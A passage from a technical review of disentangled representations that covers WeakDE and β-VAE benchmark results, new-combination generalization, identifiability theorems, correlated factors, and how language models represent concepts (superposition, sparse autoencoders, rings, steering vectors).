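| dSprites | β-VAE | 24.8 | 46.2 | 89.4 | 39.9 |
| dSprites | WeakDE | 5.8 | 28.6 | about 80 | 5.9 |
| Shapes3D | β-VAE | 19.9 | 79.0 | 99.8 | 8.0 |
| Shapes3D | WeakDE | 15.4 | 73.3 | 99.8 | 2.5 |
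| MPI3D | β-VAE | 32.6 | 51.3 | 91.3 | 19.8 |
| MPI3D | WeakDE | 17.1 | 46.2 | 83.4 | 6.0 |

The paper's main results table gives 99.8 for WeakDE's small network on dSprites, but the five individual runs average about 80. The 99.8 on Shapes3D is consistent with the individual runs.

WeakDE had the lowest SNC of all the models on every dataset. This does not count against the region definition, because a region code does not reserve a dimension for any factor. The small network's results matter more, because weak disentanglement requires that the factors be recoverable from the code. The network could recover them from WeakDE's code, but it did equally well with the β-VAE's code on Shapes3D and better on the other two datasets, although the β-VAE was trained without labels.

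In the same test, WeakDE's raw codes scored 0.014 on MIG and 0.012 on SAP, two standard measures, on dSprites. Valenti and Bacciu had reported 0.994 and 0.773 after the conversion. The β-VAE's raw codes scored 0.085 on MIG in the test.

Factors in WeakDE's code were sometimes much easier to read than the averages suggest. In one of the five runs on Shapes3D, a linear classifier recognised size 97% of the time and shape 99% of the time. In the other four, its accuracy was between 14% and 33% for size and between 35% and 71% for shape. All five runs had the same settings, so chance seems to have largely determined whether the factors ended up in a simple layout. One would expect this, because the definition requires separate regions but does not specify how to arrange them.

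Mahon and colleagues trained WeakDE for only 100 epochs in this test, but the original schedule has a warm-up of at least 1,000 epochs before the Gaussian regions enter training. If they otherwise kept that schedule, their model never had any regions, and they tested an autoencoder with evenly spread codes. It is also unclear which of the two region models they used, because they cite the first paper but describe a separate prior for each factor. They did not test the region classifier or the Relational Learner. The results therefore show how much the conversion can inflate the scores, but not how well a fully trained region model separates the factors.

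### New combinations of familiar values

Strict and weak codes should both help with combinations of factors that never occurred in training. Mahon and colleagues included WeakDE in their test of new size and shape pairings. They left one pairing out of training at a time, then used a classifier to predict both factors from the codes of images with that pairing. They did this for five pairings on dSprites, eight on Shapes3D and six on MPI3D.

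The table gives the percentage of images on which the classifier got both factors right, averaged over the runs or pairings. MTD is the model with full labels and a reserved block for each factor.

| Model | dSprites, ordinary test | dSprites, new pairings | Shapes3D, ordinary test | Shapes3D, new pairings | MPI3D, ordinary test | MPI3D, new pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 98.7 | 3.8 | 99.9 | 17.4 | 85.1 | 10.0 |
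| WeakDE | 90.6 | 1.3 | 99.6 | 10.7 | 55.4 | 7.1 |
| MTD | 99.7 | 2.9 | 100 | 1.9 | 95.7 | 5.0 |
| Guessing | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Nearly every model fails. The best result was 32.5% on Shapes3D, from a version of PartedVAE trained with some labels. That model also had the highest SNC on Shapes3D, 68.3%. In the 2024 journal version of the paper, Mahon and colleagues still describe performance on this task as "generally quite poor".

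In most of these tests, the classifier could reliably identify only one of the two factors. On dSprites, the classifier that read the β-VAE's code recognised the shape in more than 78% of the images for every missing pairing, but it got the size right in fewer than 9%. On MPI3D, it almost always got the size right but usually got the shape wrong. The paper's summary table has the opposite pattern, with 0 for shape and 62 for size on dSprites, so its shape and size columns are probably swapped for these datasets. A swap would not affect the joint scores in the table above.

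Many scores are below chance, which suggests that the classifiers learned to avoid pairings that never occurred in training. If so, the codes could be better than the scores indicate. To check this, Mahon and colleagues repeated the test with a linear classifier, which they argue cannot learn such a rule, and it did even worse. But linear classifiers also do badly on these codes with pairings seen in training, so the check does not settle whether the fault lies in the code or the classifier.

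*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examined where the encoder puts images of new combinations. A 2021 study by several of the same researchers had found that highly disentangled VAEs could handle a single missing combination of all the factors, but failed when a whole range was missing, such as every square on the right-hand side of the image. Mahon and colleagues objected that the 2021 study judged models by the images their decoders produced, which reveals little about the code. The 2022 study had already addressed that objection by looking directly at the encoder's output.

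To get well-separated codes, Montero and colleagues gave a model two images and an instruction such as "shape", and the model had to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. In typical successful runs, the match between factors and dimensions scored above 0.95. The team then left out all squares on the right of dSprites images, all blue and purple pills in Shapes3D, and all cylinders in the upper range of the robot arm's vertical movement in MPI3D.

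The models usually drew the object in the right place or colour but with the wrong shape, for example an ellipse instead of a square. The encoder's codes were wrong too. On dSprites and Shapes3D, it put the new combinations among the codes of familiar ones, and on MPI3D the codes were more scattered and slightly shifted. In another experiment, an encoder trained to output the true factor values directly, which forces the code to be strictly disentangled, still misplaced the new combinations.

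Whether a model succeeds depends on how the factors combine in the image. In Shapes3D, the colours of the floor and the wall affect different pixels, so a model can learn each from its own part of the picture. When Montero and colleagues left out some pairings of floor and wall colour, the models handled them correctly. The models failed with shape and position, which jointly determine the same pixels. Size and shape also affect the same pixels, so the test by Mahon and colleagues is one of the hard cases.

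The number of shapes also mattered. When the images contained only circles, a model with a decoder designed for spatial position correctly placed circles in an area that was empty during training. The same kind of model failed when the images contained triangles and squares, and squares were missing from that area during training. CascadeVAE, which has separate discrete latent variables for categories such as shape, also failed on the missing squares in dSprites. Treating shape as a category was therefore not enough, and region codes treat every factor as a category.

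These results also affect the rejection threshold. If the training images include no yellow circles and the encoder places a yellow circle among the yellow squares, the circle's code has high probability under a familiar region. The model would then accept the image and confidently classify it as a square.

A decoder can fail even when its codes are correct. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained decoders alone, giving them perfectly separate codes for the horizontal and vertical position of a blurred spot. They tried several kinds of code, including a single number for each coordinate, and left some positions out of training. For those positions, the decoders overlaid images memorised from training instead of drawing one spot in the right place. They got networks to generalise from little data by forcing them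 to render the separate factors in the image.

The program that uses the code also matters. *Independent Density Estimation* (2025) describes a toy test with 9,000 pairs of a fully disentangled code and a description. Six descriptions, such as "red metal ball", never appeared in training. The paper's own model handled these missing descriptions better than a model based on CLIP, a system for matching images to text, even though both received fully disentangled codes.

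Better separation can still help on photographs. *FlowComposer* (2026) studies models that recognise new pairings of an attribute and an object. Removing the component that separates attributes from objects clearly lowered the overall scores on all the datasets tested. Even with the component, each half of the code still contained much information about the other, so the separation was far from complete. On some datasets, the component also removed useful information.

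The training objective also affects how well a model handles new combinations. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) added a continuous training signal to MaskGIT, an image generator that predicts discrete tokens. MaskGIT's internal representations became more disentangled and it handled new combinations better, though still not as well as generators whose main objective is continuous. The experiment does not show whether the disentanglement caused the improvement. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the link between disentanglement and handling new combinations as unclear.

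A stricter condition appears in the title of *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026). In a linear, orthogonal code, each factor adds its own shift to the code, and shifts for different factors are at right angles. A code with one region per value can come close to this, but a code with one region per combination, such as the shuffled Code E, need not.

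## Which kinds of disentanglement can be recovered from data?

The five WeakDE runs suggest that chance plays a large part in what a network learns. But the data may not determine the factors at all, which is a deeper problem. If two models produce exactly the same images and one of them mixes the factors, neither more images nor longer training can show which model is right.

A model is identifiable if every version of it that perfectly fits the data recovers the true factors, up to stated harmless changes such as their order. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) separates statistical identifiability, which means that a network's codes agree from one training run to the next, from structural identifiability, which means that they match the true factors. A network that mixed colour and shape in the same way every time could be statistically identifiable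 without being structurally identifiable.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Suppose an object's size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent, each on a scale that makes it a standard Gaussian, and a decoder g draws the image. The probability density of a pair of values is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the code by 45 degrees does not change it:

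ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

A second decoder can undo the rotation and then apply g. It generates each image as often as the first decoder does, but in the second model a change in size alters both latent coordinates. Someone with only the images cannot tell which model produced them, however many they have.

Locatello and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond Gaussian factors to any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. Infinitely many one-to-one maps turn the factors into new variables that have exactly the same distribution, although almost everywhere each new variable depends on every factor. For factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can build such a map by converting each value to a Gaussian one, rotating, and converting back, which leaves the points spread evenly over the square. For example, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28,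 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82).

The theorem does not cover discrete factors, but the same difficulty arises with Code E, the shuffled layout of the six coloured shapes. If the six pictures are equally common, all 720 ways of assigning them to the six points give the same distribution of codes.

The theorem concerns arbitrary decoders, but real images may have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs assumptions about the model to narrow down the solutions, and assumptions about the data to ensure that the remaining solution is the true one. Their experiments suggest that the usual VAEs don't make enough assumptions of either kind. They found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models among their 14,000 without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on other datasets.

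### What pairs of images add

Pairs of images can rule out the rotated code. Suppose two images show objects of sizes 1 and 2, both with brightness 0. Only one coordinate of the true code changes between the images, but both coordinates of the rotated code change, from (0.71, 0.71) to (1.41, 1.41). A model that requires one coordinate to stay fixed within each pair cannot produce this pair from the rotated code.

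Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved a theorem about pairs of images that share a random set of factors, with the other factors redrawn for the second image. Given unlimited pairs, any model with this structure that matches the distribution of the pairs recovers each factor in its own coordinate, up to the order of the coordinates and an invertible change to each one. The theorem doesn't require knowing which factors changed, but it assumes that the number of changed factors is fixed and known.

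The theorem also requires enough variation in which factors the pairs share. If every pair shares size and brightness and differs only in position, the pairs contain no information that separates size from brightness, and a code may mix the two. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that, for each factor, there is some chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs.

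In practice the number of changed factors is usually unknown, so the Ada-GVAE algorithm estimates it. It encodes both images and measures how far apart the two clouds are along each coordinate. The cut-off is halfway between the largest and smallest of these distances. If the distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 5.1, the cut-off is 2.6, so the model treats the first two coordinates as shared and, in each, replaces the two clouds with their average. The estimate is always right if the encoder is already disentangled, but at the start of training it isn't. Still, in a study of more than 15,000 models on five datasets, the method reliably learned disentangled codes, and the researchers could choose between models without labels.

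### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu and colleagues asked what each kind of hint guarantees. They split disentanglement into two properties. A coordinate is consistent with size if the drawn size stays the same whenever that coordinate is fixed. It is restricted to size if changing only that coordinate changes only the size. The three decoders below turn a code (z₁, z₂) into a size and a brightness.

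| Size drawn | Brightness drawn | Is z₁ consistent with size? | Is z₁ restricted to size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | z₁ + z₂ | yes | no |
| z₁ + z₂ | z₂ | no | yes |
| z₁ | z₂ | yes | yes |

Only the last decoder disentangles size. The first appears to if we look only at images with the same z₁, and the second appears to if we look only at a latent traversal of z₁.

Shu and colleagues proved that three kinds of supervision on size guarantee consistency: labels for size, pairs of images that share their size, and pairs in which the larger object is marked. None of them guarantees restrictiveness. A model that matches the size labels may still behave like the first decoder in the table, where changing the size also changes the brightness. Pairs in which only the size differs guarantee restrictiveness instead.

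If z₂ is consistent with brightness, then changing z₁ cannot affect brightness, so z₁ is restricted to size. Consistency for every factor therefore gives full disentanglement. Combining pairs that share size and shape with pairs that share shape and colour guarantees consistency for shape alone.

Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. But across 864 models of Shapes3D, each trained with hints about a single factor, models with high consistency usually had high restrictiveness too. The hints guaranteed only one of the two properties, so the correlation must come from the networks themselves. Shu and colleagues think it has misled researchers into believing that labels for an image's content, such as which digit it shows, are enough to separate content from style.

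### Experiments as hints

In physics, an experiment can serve as the hint. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* considers an object with mass m and charge q. One experiment measures the gravitational force, mg, and another measures the force in an electric field, qE. The code must let a decoder predict each result from its own set of coordinates, using no more coordinates than needed.

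If the experimenter can run either experiment alone or both together, every such code stores mass and charge in separate coordinates. A code that stores m and m + q fails because the electric experiment depends only on the charge, but the decoder would need two coordinates to recover it. If the electric experiment can only be run together with the gravitational one, a code that stores m and m + q is valid, since the decoder can subtract the mass to find the charge. In that case, only the mass is guaranteed its own coordinate.

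The general theorem concerns the group of coordinates that several experiments share. Any two minimal codes contain the same information in that group, but they may arrange it differently. If two properties always appear in the same experiments, the theorem does not guarantee that they are separated.

### Strict and block guarantees

The theorem about pairs and the theorem about experiments allow different harmless changes. The table compares the two theorems for an object with position (x, y) and hue c, and adds the grid theorem of Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

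| Guarantee | Harmless changes | A code that counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | reordering, and an invertible change to each coordinate | (2y, c³, −x) |
| Block, with position as one factor | reordering the blocks, and any invertible change inside a block | (c³ \| x + y, x − y) |
| Grid | reordering, and reversing a scale; only the cell is recovered | (third row, first hue band, second column) |

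With the block code, a user can copy the whole position from one image to another without affecting the hue. But moving the object sideways changes both numbers in the position block, and the guarantee does not determine how they change. The user would need a few labelled examples to find out. The advantage of a block is that it can hold a circular factor or a body pose.

Pairs of images can identify blocks as well as single coordinates, and Fumero and colleagues' paired training belongs to this line of work.

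### Factors defined by their effect on the image

All these hints add information to the images. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, instead make assumptions about how the factors produce an image. They define two factors as separate if they act on the image in separate ways, even if their values are statistically dependent. Changing how often each combination of values occurs therefore doesn't affect whether the factors count as separate.

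The simplest version requires factors to affect different pixels. Let D<sub>i</sub>g(u) be the list of pixel changes when factor i moves slightly in direction u, and let • multiply two lists entry by entry. Factors i and j are independent in this sense if

D<sub>i</sub>g(u) • D<sub>j</sub>g(v) = 0

for all directions u and v, whatever the current values of the factors. At any moment, no pixel responds to both. The pixels need not stay the same. In a picture of two balls on a black background, moving one ball changes the pixels around its edge, wherever it happens to be, and moving the other changes different ones, as long as the balls don't touch.

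Separate pixels alone do not determine the factors. Suppose factor A has two dimensions, a₁ and a₂, factor B has one, b, and an image has three pixels with the brightnesses

(a₁, a₂, b)

The true blocks are {a₁, a₂} and {b}. But a model with the blocks {a₁, b} and {a₂} also has no pixel that responds to two blocks. It has split A and joined one half to B. Now add a fourth pixel:

(a₁, a₂, b, a₁ + a₂)

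The wrong model no longer works, because the new pixel depends on both of the model's blocks. Factor A is now irreducible, which means that we cannot split it into two parts that affect different pixels, even along other directions such as a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. A one-dimensional factor is always irreducible.

Suppose that the true factors are irreducible and affect separate pixels, and that a learned decoder reproduces the images with the same number of blocks, also affecting separate pixels. By the theorem, each learned block then matches one true factor, up to the order of the blocks and an invertible change inside each. This holds because a factor spread over two learned blocks would be split into two parts that affect different pixels, which irreducibility rules out. If the decoder has fewer blocks than there are factors, some blocks hold several whole factors.

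The match at first holds only locally, for small changes around each image. Matthes and colleagues extend it to all images if the set of possible factor values is connected, has no holes, and stays connected when any one factor is fixed. Even two balls that never overlap break the no-holes condition, because one can travel in a loop around the other, but Matthes and colleagues note that this condition can be relaxed.

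This version separates objects better than it separates their properties. The colour and position of one ball both affect the pixels at its edge, so they belong to the same irreducible factor. Floor colour and wall colour in Shapes3D, however, count as separate factors, and they were the pair that Montero and colleagues' models could recombine.

Shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion all break the condition, because one pixel then responds to two objects. Matthes and colleagues prove similar theorems under weaker conditions:

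- Two factors may share pixels if each also affects some that the other doesn't. This allows many shadows and reflections, but fails for an object that is visible only in a mirror. The theorem also needs further assumptions about the learned decoder.
- The true factors may be the description in which each dimension affects the fewest pixels, so that any mixture affects more. For one-dimensional factors, this can fail only if they share more than half of their pixels.
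- The image may be a sum of one picture per factor. This allows some see-through objects, but generally excludes occlusion, shadows and reflections.

The fewest-pixels condition is too hard to optimise directly, so Matthes and colleagues trained autoencoders with a simpler penalty, which multiplies each pixel's sensitivity to one block by its sensitivity to another and adds up the results. On artificial data with two, three or five blocks, the penalty worked when few outputs depended on several blocks. With more overlap, training more often ended in a poor solution.

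### Correlated factors

Tall people tend to have long feet, so a dataset of people contains few short people with long feet. Most models that aim for independent coordinates have trouble with such data.

Suppose height h and foot length f are Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference are independent, with standard deviations of about 1.90 and 0.63, so a code that stores (h + f)/1.90 and (h − f)/0.63 matches a standard Gaussian prior exactly. A code with one coordinate for height and another for foot length does not, because its coordinates are correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proved more generally that if the true factors are dependent and the prior makes the latent dimensions independent, a model can match the data perfectly only if its code is entangled.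 The entangled model then fits better than the disentangled one, whereas Locatello and colleagues showed that it can fit equally well.

They then trained 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which two factors were correlated. The table shows how entangled those two factors were in the models trained without supervision. A higher score means more entanglement.

| Correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None | Median of other pairs, strong correlation |
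|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets, perhaps because the models did not separate the factors in those two well even without a correlation. On Shapes3D, as in the example of height and foot length, one dimension typically followed the common trend of size and orientation, and another followed departures from it.

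Despite this entanglement, one model that Träuble and colleagues examined closely could redraw combinations of size and orientation that were absent from its training data. The codes for these new images extended the slanted grid formed by the codes for familiar ones. Size and orientation both have a natural order, which helps a network extrapolate, whereas the failures that Montero and colleagues reported involved shape, which has none.

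A little supervision repaired the codes. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression from the two entangled dimensions to the two factors reduced the score on Shapes3D from 0.38 to 0.17 under strong correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 under medium correlation. Training on pairs that differed in one factor worked better still, often giving a perfect DCI score regardless of the correlation strength, even though the pairs followed the correlated distribution.

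Correlation between factors also distorts the scores. Because height and foot length are correlated, a coordinate that encodes only height still carries information about foot length, so a score based on mutual information penalises a perfect code. Shu and colleagues avoid this by checking what changes when they fix one variable and vary the others.

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) requires only that every combination of factor values be possible, which is weaker than requiring the factors to be independent. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so animal and background are correlated, but a cow on sand can still occur. For each pair of latent dimensions, the method takes the values seen in a batch of images, forms every combination of them, and measures the distance from each combination to the nearest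 code in the batch. The largest of these distances is the penalty.

Suppose the true factors fill a square from −1 to 1 in both directions. A strict code fills the same square, so the penalty is zero, even if most points lie near a diagonal. A code rotated by 45 degrees fills a diamond with tips at −1.41 and 1.41 on each axis. The combination (1.41, 1.41) is then at a distance of 1 from the nearest code, so the penalty is 1.

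In experiments with more than 20,000 models, the penalty raised DCI disentanglement by up to 61% compared with standard methods. But a zero penalty does not guarantee disentanglement. The map that sends (0.9, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.82) mixes two factors and still fills the whole square, so its penalty is also zero. Roth and colleagues accept that their method relies on the built-in tendencies of autoencoders as well as the penalty.

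### Axis alignment without labels

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) supplies the missing condition by assuming that small changes in different factors change the image in directions at right angles to each other. Factors can meet this condition even if they affect the same pixels. When a white disc on a black background moves right, the pixels on its right edge get brighter and those on its left edge get darker. When it grows, both edges get brighter. Multiplying the two sets of changes pixel by pixel gives positive numbers on the right and negative ones on the left, which sum to zero, so the two changes are at right angles. Width and overall size would not meet the condition, because increasing either one brightens both edges.

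Requiring right angles is not enough to identify the factors. A ball's position on a rectangular field can be given as (x, y) or as a distance and direction from the centre, and in both cases changing one coordinate moves the ball at right angles to changing the other. But only x and y can take every combination of their values, because the ball can reach its greatest distance from the centre only at a corner. Simon and colleagues prove that requiring both right angles and every combination of values identifies the factors in the strict sense, even if the factors are correlated. Which coordinates meet both requirements depends on the region the data cover. On a ring-shaped running track, distance and direction can take every combination, apart from a break where the angle starts again, but x and y cannot.

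The proof also assumes that any interaction between factors is already visible when they vary one at a time. This condition matters because earlier work had shown that right angles alone do not identify independent factors. However, the condition is hard to check on real images.

Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, networks that can run both forwards and backwards, on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Flows trained with a penalty for departures from right angles often recovered the factors almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were correlated, while flows trained without the penalty consistently failed.

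One explanation for why VAEs disentangle at all is that the usual encoder maps each image to a Gaussian with diagonal covariance, which makes training favour decoders whose latent coordinates change the image in orthogonal directions. Simon and colleagues replaced this Gaussian in a β-VAE with a more flexible distribution and kept everything else the same. Averaged over ten runs, DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. A prior with independent dimensions is therefore not the only cause of disentanglement.

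Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, derives the link to right angles exactly. At the optimum of a VAE with Gaussian noise, the covariance Σ of the cloud for image x satisfies

Σ<sup>−1</sup> = I + (1/βσ²) · E[J<sup>T</sup>J − (x − d(z))<sup>T</sup>H]

Here d is the decoder, σ² is the variance of its noise, and J and H are the decoder's first and second derivatives. An off-diagonal entry of J<sup>T</sup>J is zero when the two corresponding coordinates change the image in orthogonal directions. The usual encoder allows only a diagonal Σ, so training favours decoders that make the right-hand side diagonal too.

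In the linear case, this determines the code up to the order and sign of its dimensions if the factors differ in how strongly they affect the image. If two factors affect the image equally, rotating them carries no penalty, as in the earlier comparison of Codes A and B.

For other decoders, Allen proves the same guarantee when both the decoder and the true process meet two conditions. Different coordinates must change the output in perpendicular directions, and the size of one coordinate's effect must not depend on the others. dSprites does not meet the second condition, since moving a large shape changes more pixels than moving a small one. Training also pushes the decoder toward these conditions only on average over each cloud. Allen suggests that this is why VAEs disentangle inconsistently, and why a larger β, which widens the clouds, helps.

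These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the theorem places no restrictions on the decoder. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) still states that unsupervised disentanglement generally cannot be guaranteed without added structure. It is not yet known how often real images have the structure that these proofs assume.

### Do the region models have a guarantee?

No theorem of this kind seems to exist for Valenti and Bacciu's models, which rely on labelled images.

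The nearest result is Barin-Pacela and colleagues' grid theorem, which needs no labels. Rotating a Gaussian goes undetected because each code moves along a circle on which the density is constant. Even when the distribution of factors is known, a flexible enough map can always move points along lines of equal density in this way. Sudden jumps in the density block this movement, so the theorem needs at least one jump along every factor, and a Gaussian has none. Barin-Pacela and colleagues state that the theorem is about dividing continuous factors into intervals and does not cover factors that are discrete to begin with, such as the shapes and colours in a region model. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proves that a model can recover what it calls atomic regions, but these appear to be sets of latent variables, not areas of the latent space.

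Shu and colleagues' theorem about labels allows discrete latent variables, so it could give region models a partial guarantee. We can treat the region number as one latent variable and the position inside the region as another. If a model matched the joint distribution of images and labels exactly, the region would determine the labelled factors. But the first region model's training does not enforce this match, because its discriminator never receives the labels.

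Even an exact match would guarantee only consistency, meaning that the labelled factors stay the same when a code moves within its region. Moving to another region could still change the unlabelled factors. Pairs of images that differ only in the labelled factors would also guarantee restrictiveness, which rules out such changes.

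## Do language models give each concept one dimension?

Most of the work so far starts from a known list of factors, or at least assumes that a short list exists. Nobody has such a list for a language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Researchers who study the inside of these models speak of concepts, and have to find out which ones a network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, treats a concept as information that people can recognise as the same across different contexts, whether or not it matches a familiar human category.

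Language models do not seem to follow the strict rule of one dimension per concept. Recent work suggests that most neurons respond mainly to one concept, but a single concept often involves several neurons, and some concepts need more than one dimension in any coordinate system.

### Neurons, directions and subspaces

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn adds to this list. Part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream.

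A concept can occupy a single neuron, as colour occupies the first coordinate of Code A. It can also occupy a direction, where its value is a weighted sum of many numbers, as with colour in Code B. Some concepts need a subspace of two or more dimensions, as the arrow's angle does. Only the first case satisfies the strict rule, but many researchers also accept a direction, which amounts to applying the strict rule after a rotation.

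The word "concept" also has two uses. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept as a set of possible outcomes, such as the 28 professions in a collection of biographies, which is close to a factor. Other researchers look for features, such as "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", which are more like single values of a factor. The day of the week would take one dimension if each factor had its own, but seven if each feature did.

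### Why dictionary learning assumes more features than dimensions

Disentanglement researchers usually give a model more latent dimensions than the data has factors. A model trained on Shapes3D, for example, has six factors to encode and typically ten or more dimensions. Researchers who study language models assume the reverse, because texts mention far more things than the residual stream has dimensions.

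*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) is based on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each feature as a direction. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

A plane can hold three features if they rarely occur together. Suppose "music" has the direction (1, 0), "law" has (−0.5, 0.87) and "cooking" has (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, we multiply the code by the feature's direction entry by entry, add up the results and replace a negative total with zero. A text about law has the code (−0.5, 0.87), which gives 1 for law and 0 for the other two. A text about law and cooking has the code (−1, 0), which gives 0.5 for each of them and 0 for music. If all three features are present, the code is (0, 0), which gives 0 for every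 feature. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. With thousands of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to right angles, so the features interfere less.

Dictionary learning tries to undo this packing. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, whose code is much longer than its input. Templeton and colleagues trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The decoder rebuilds the residual stream x as

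x̂ = b + Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> d<sub>i</sub>

Here d<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature i, f<sub>i</sub> is its strength, which is never negative, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> ‖d<sub>i</sub>‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, so most of them stay at zero. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. One of its features responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. The dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variation in the residual stream. In the largest, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

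A dictionary is an attempt to build a strict code, with one entry for each feature. But the method assumes, without testing, that a feature has one dimension. Each entry can only scale a single direction, so a concept that needs a plane has to appear as several entries. The researcher also chooses the number of entries, which affects which concepts the dictionary can include. Templeton and colleagues found that how large a dictionary must be to include a feature for a concept is systematically related to how common the concept is.

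### Rings of days and months

Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as rings. This fits the argument about the arrow, since both sequences return to their starting point. Hewitt (2026) points out in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one can still read such rings with a linear rule.

If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal steps around a circle, the first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A threshold of 0.8 on that coordinate picks out Monday, and every other day has its own direction that works the same way. Representing the day of the week takes two dimensions, because some days, such as Tuesday and Sunday, have the same first coordinate. Whether the circle breaks the rule of one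 dimension per concept therefore depends on whether the concept is "Monday" or "day of the week".

Anthropic's interpretability team had a similar view in July 2024. It wrote on its research website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that it cared more about whether features behave linearly than about whether they have one dimension. If features with several dimensions exist, it expected most interpretability work to adapt with little change. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published there in October 2025, found geometric structure behind the way a language model performs a counting task.

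Hewitt challenges the linear part as well. Researchers can steer a language model by adding a vector to its internal numbers while it runs. If a direction stands for one concept, a longer vector in that direction should give more of that concept. But Hewitt found a direction in which vectors of four different lengths steered a model towards four different tasks. Hewitt also found two vectors that steered towards two different tasks, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third.

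Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so a model may never produce them by itself. Hewitt responds to this objection that vectors found in other ways are no more natural, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it. The experiment shows that a direction can have several effects, so steering successfully with a vector at one strength is weak evidence that its direction belongs to one concept. It does not show that models normally store four concepts along one direction, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

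### Memory and context

A language model can answer a question using what it learned in training or a passage in the prompt. Earlier research represented the choice between these two sources as a position along a single direction, with training knowledge at one end and the prompt at the other. In *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) argue that one direction (a rank-1 subspace) is not enough, because the two sources can also agree or complement each other.

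Suppose the single number is the strength of memory minus the strength of context. It is zero when both are strong and also when both are weak, so nobody can recover the two strengths from it. Islam and colleagues therefore fitted a rank-2 subspace, a plane with one direction u<sub>c</sub> for context and another, u<sub>p</sub>, for memory, at right angles to each other. They split the model's internal vector h into

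h = (I − P)h + u<sub>c</sub>⟨u<sub>c</sub>, h⟩ + u<sub>p</sub>⟨u<sub>p</sub>, h⟩

where the products in angle brackets are the two strengths and (I − P)h is everything outside the plane. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. On a single direction, the values for conflicting, supportive and other cases overlapped and averaged close to zero. Two dimensions were enough to explain all the measured variation.

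Islam and colleagues also set the context and memory strengths by hand. In 83% to 96% of cases, the model's answers matched those it gave when a prompt told it which source to use. In a further test, the unmodified model hallucinated (included unsupported content) in 243 of 450 responses. Raising the context strength reduced this to 221, lowering the memory strength reduced it to 202, and doing both reduced it to 193. They report a p-value of 0.048 by Fisher's exact test for raising the context strength, but the counts give about 0.16, so the evidence that this change alone helps is weak. An earlier method that does not use the plane prevented more hallucinations, and they conclude that the memory direction is not the complete cause.

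This result counts against a single dimension for the balance between two sources, but it fits one dimension for each source. The plane has two directions, each with one meaning, as the strict rule requires once rotations are allowed. Islam and colleagues built this into their method by requiring one direction per source, and left the possibility of a third dimension to future work.

### Splitting the space without labels

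*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) looks for the subspaces without deciding beforehand what they should contain. It starts from the observation that many features exclude each other. For example, if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it is not Bob. Such features form a group, much as the values of a factor do, and a model can fit them into few dimensions because they never interfere. Features from different groups often occur together, so a model does better to keep the groups orthogonal.

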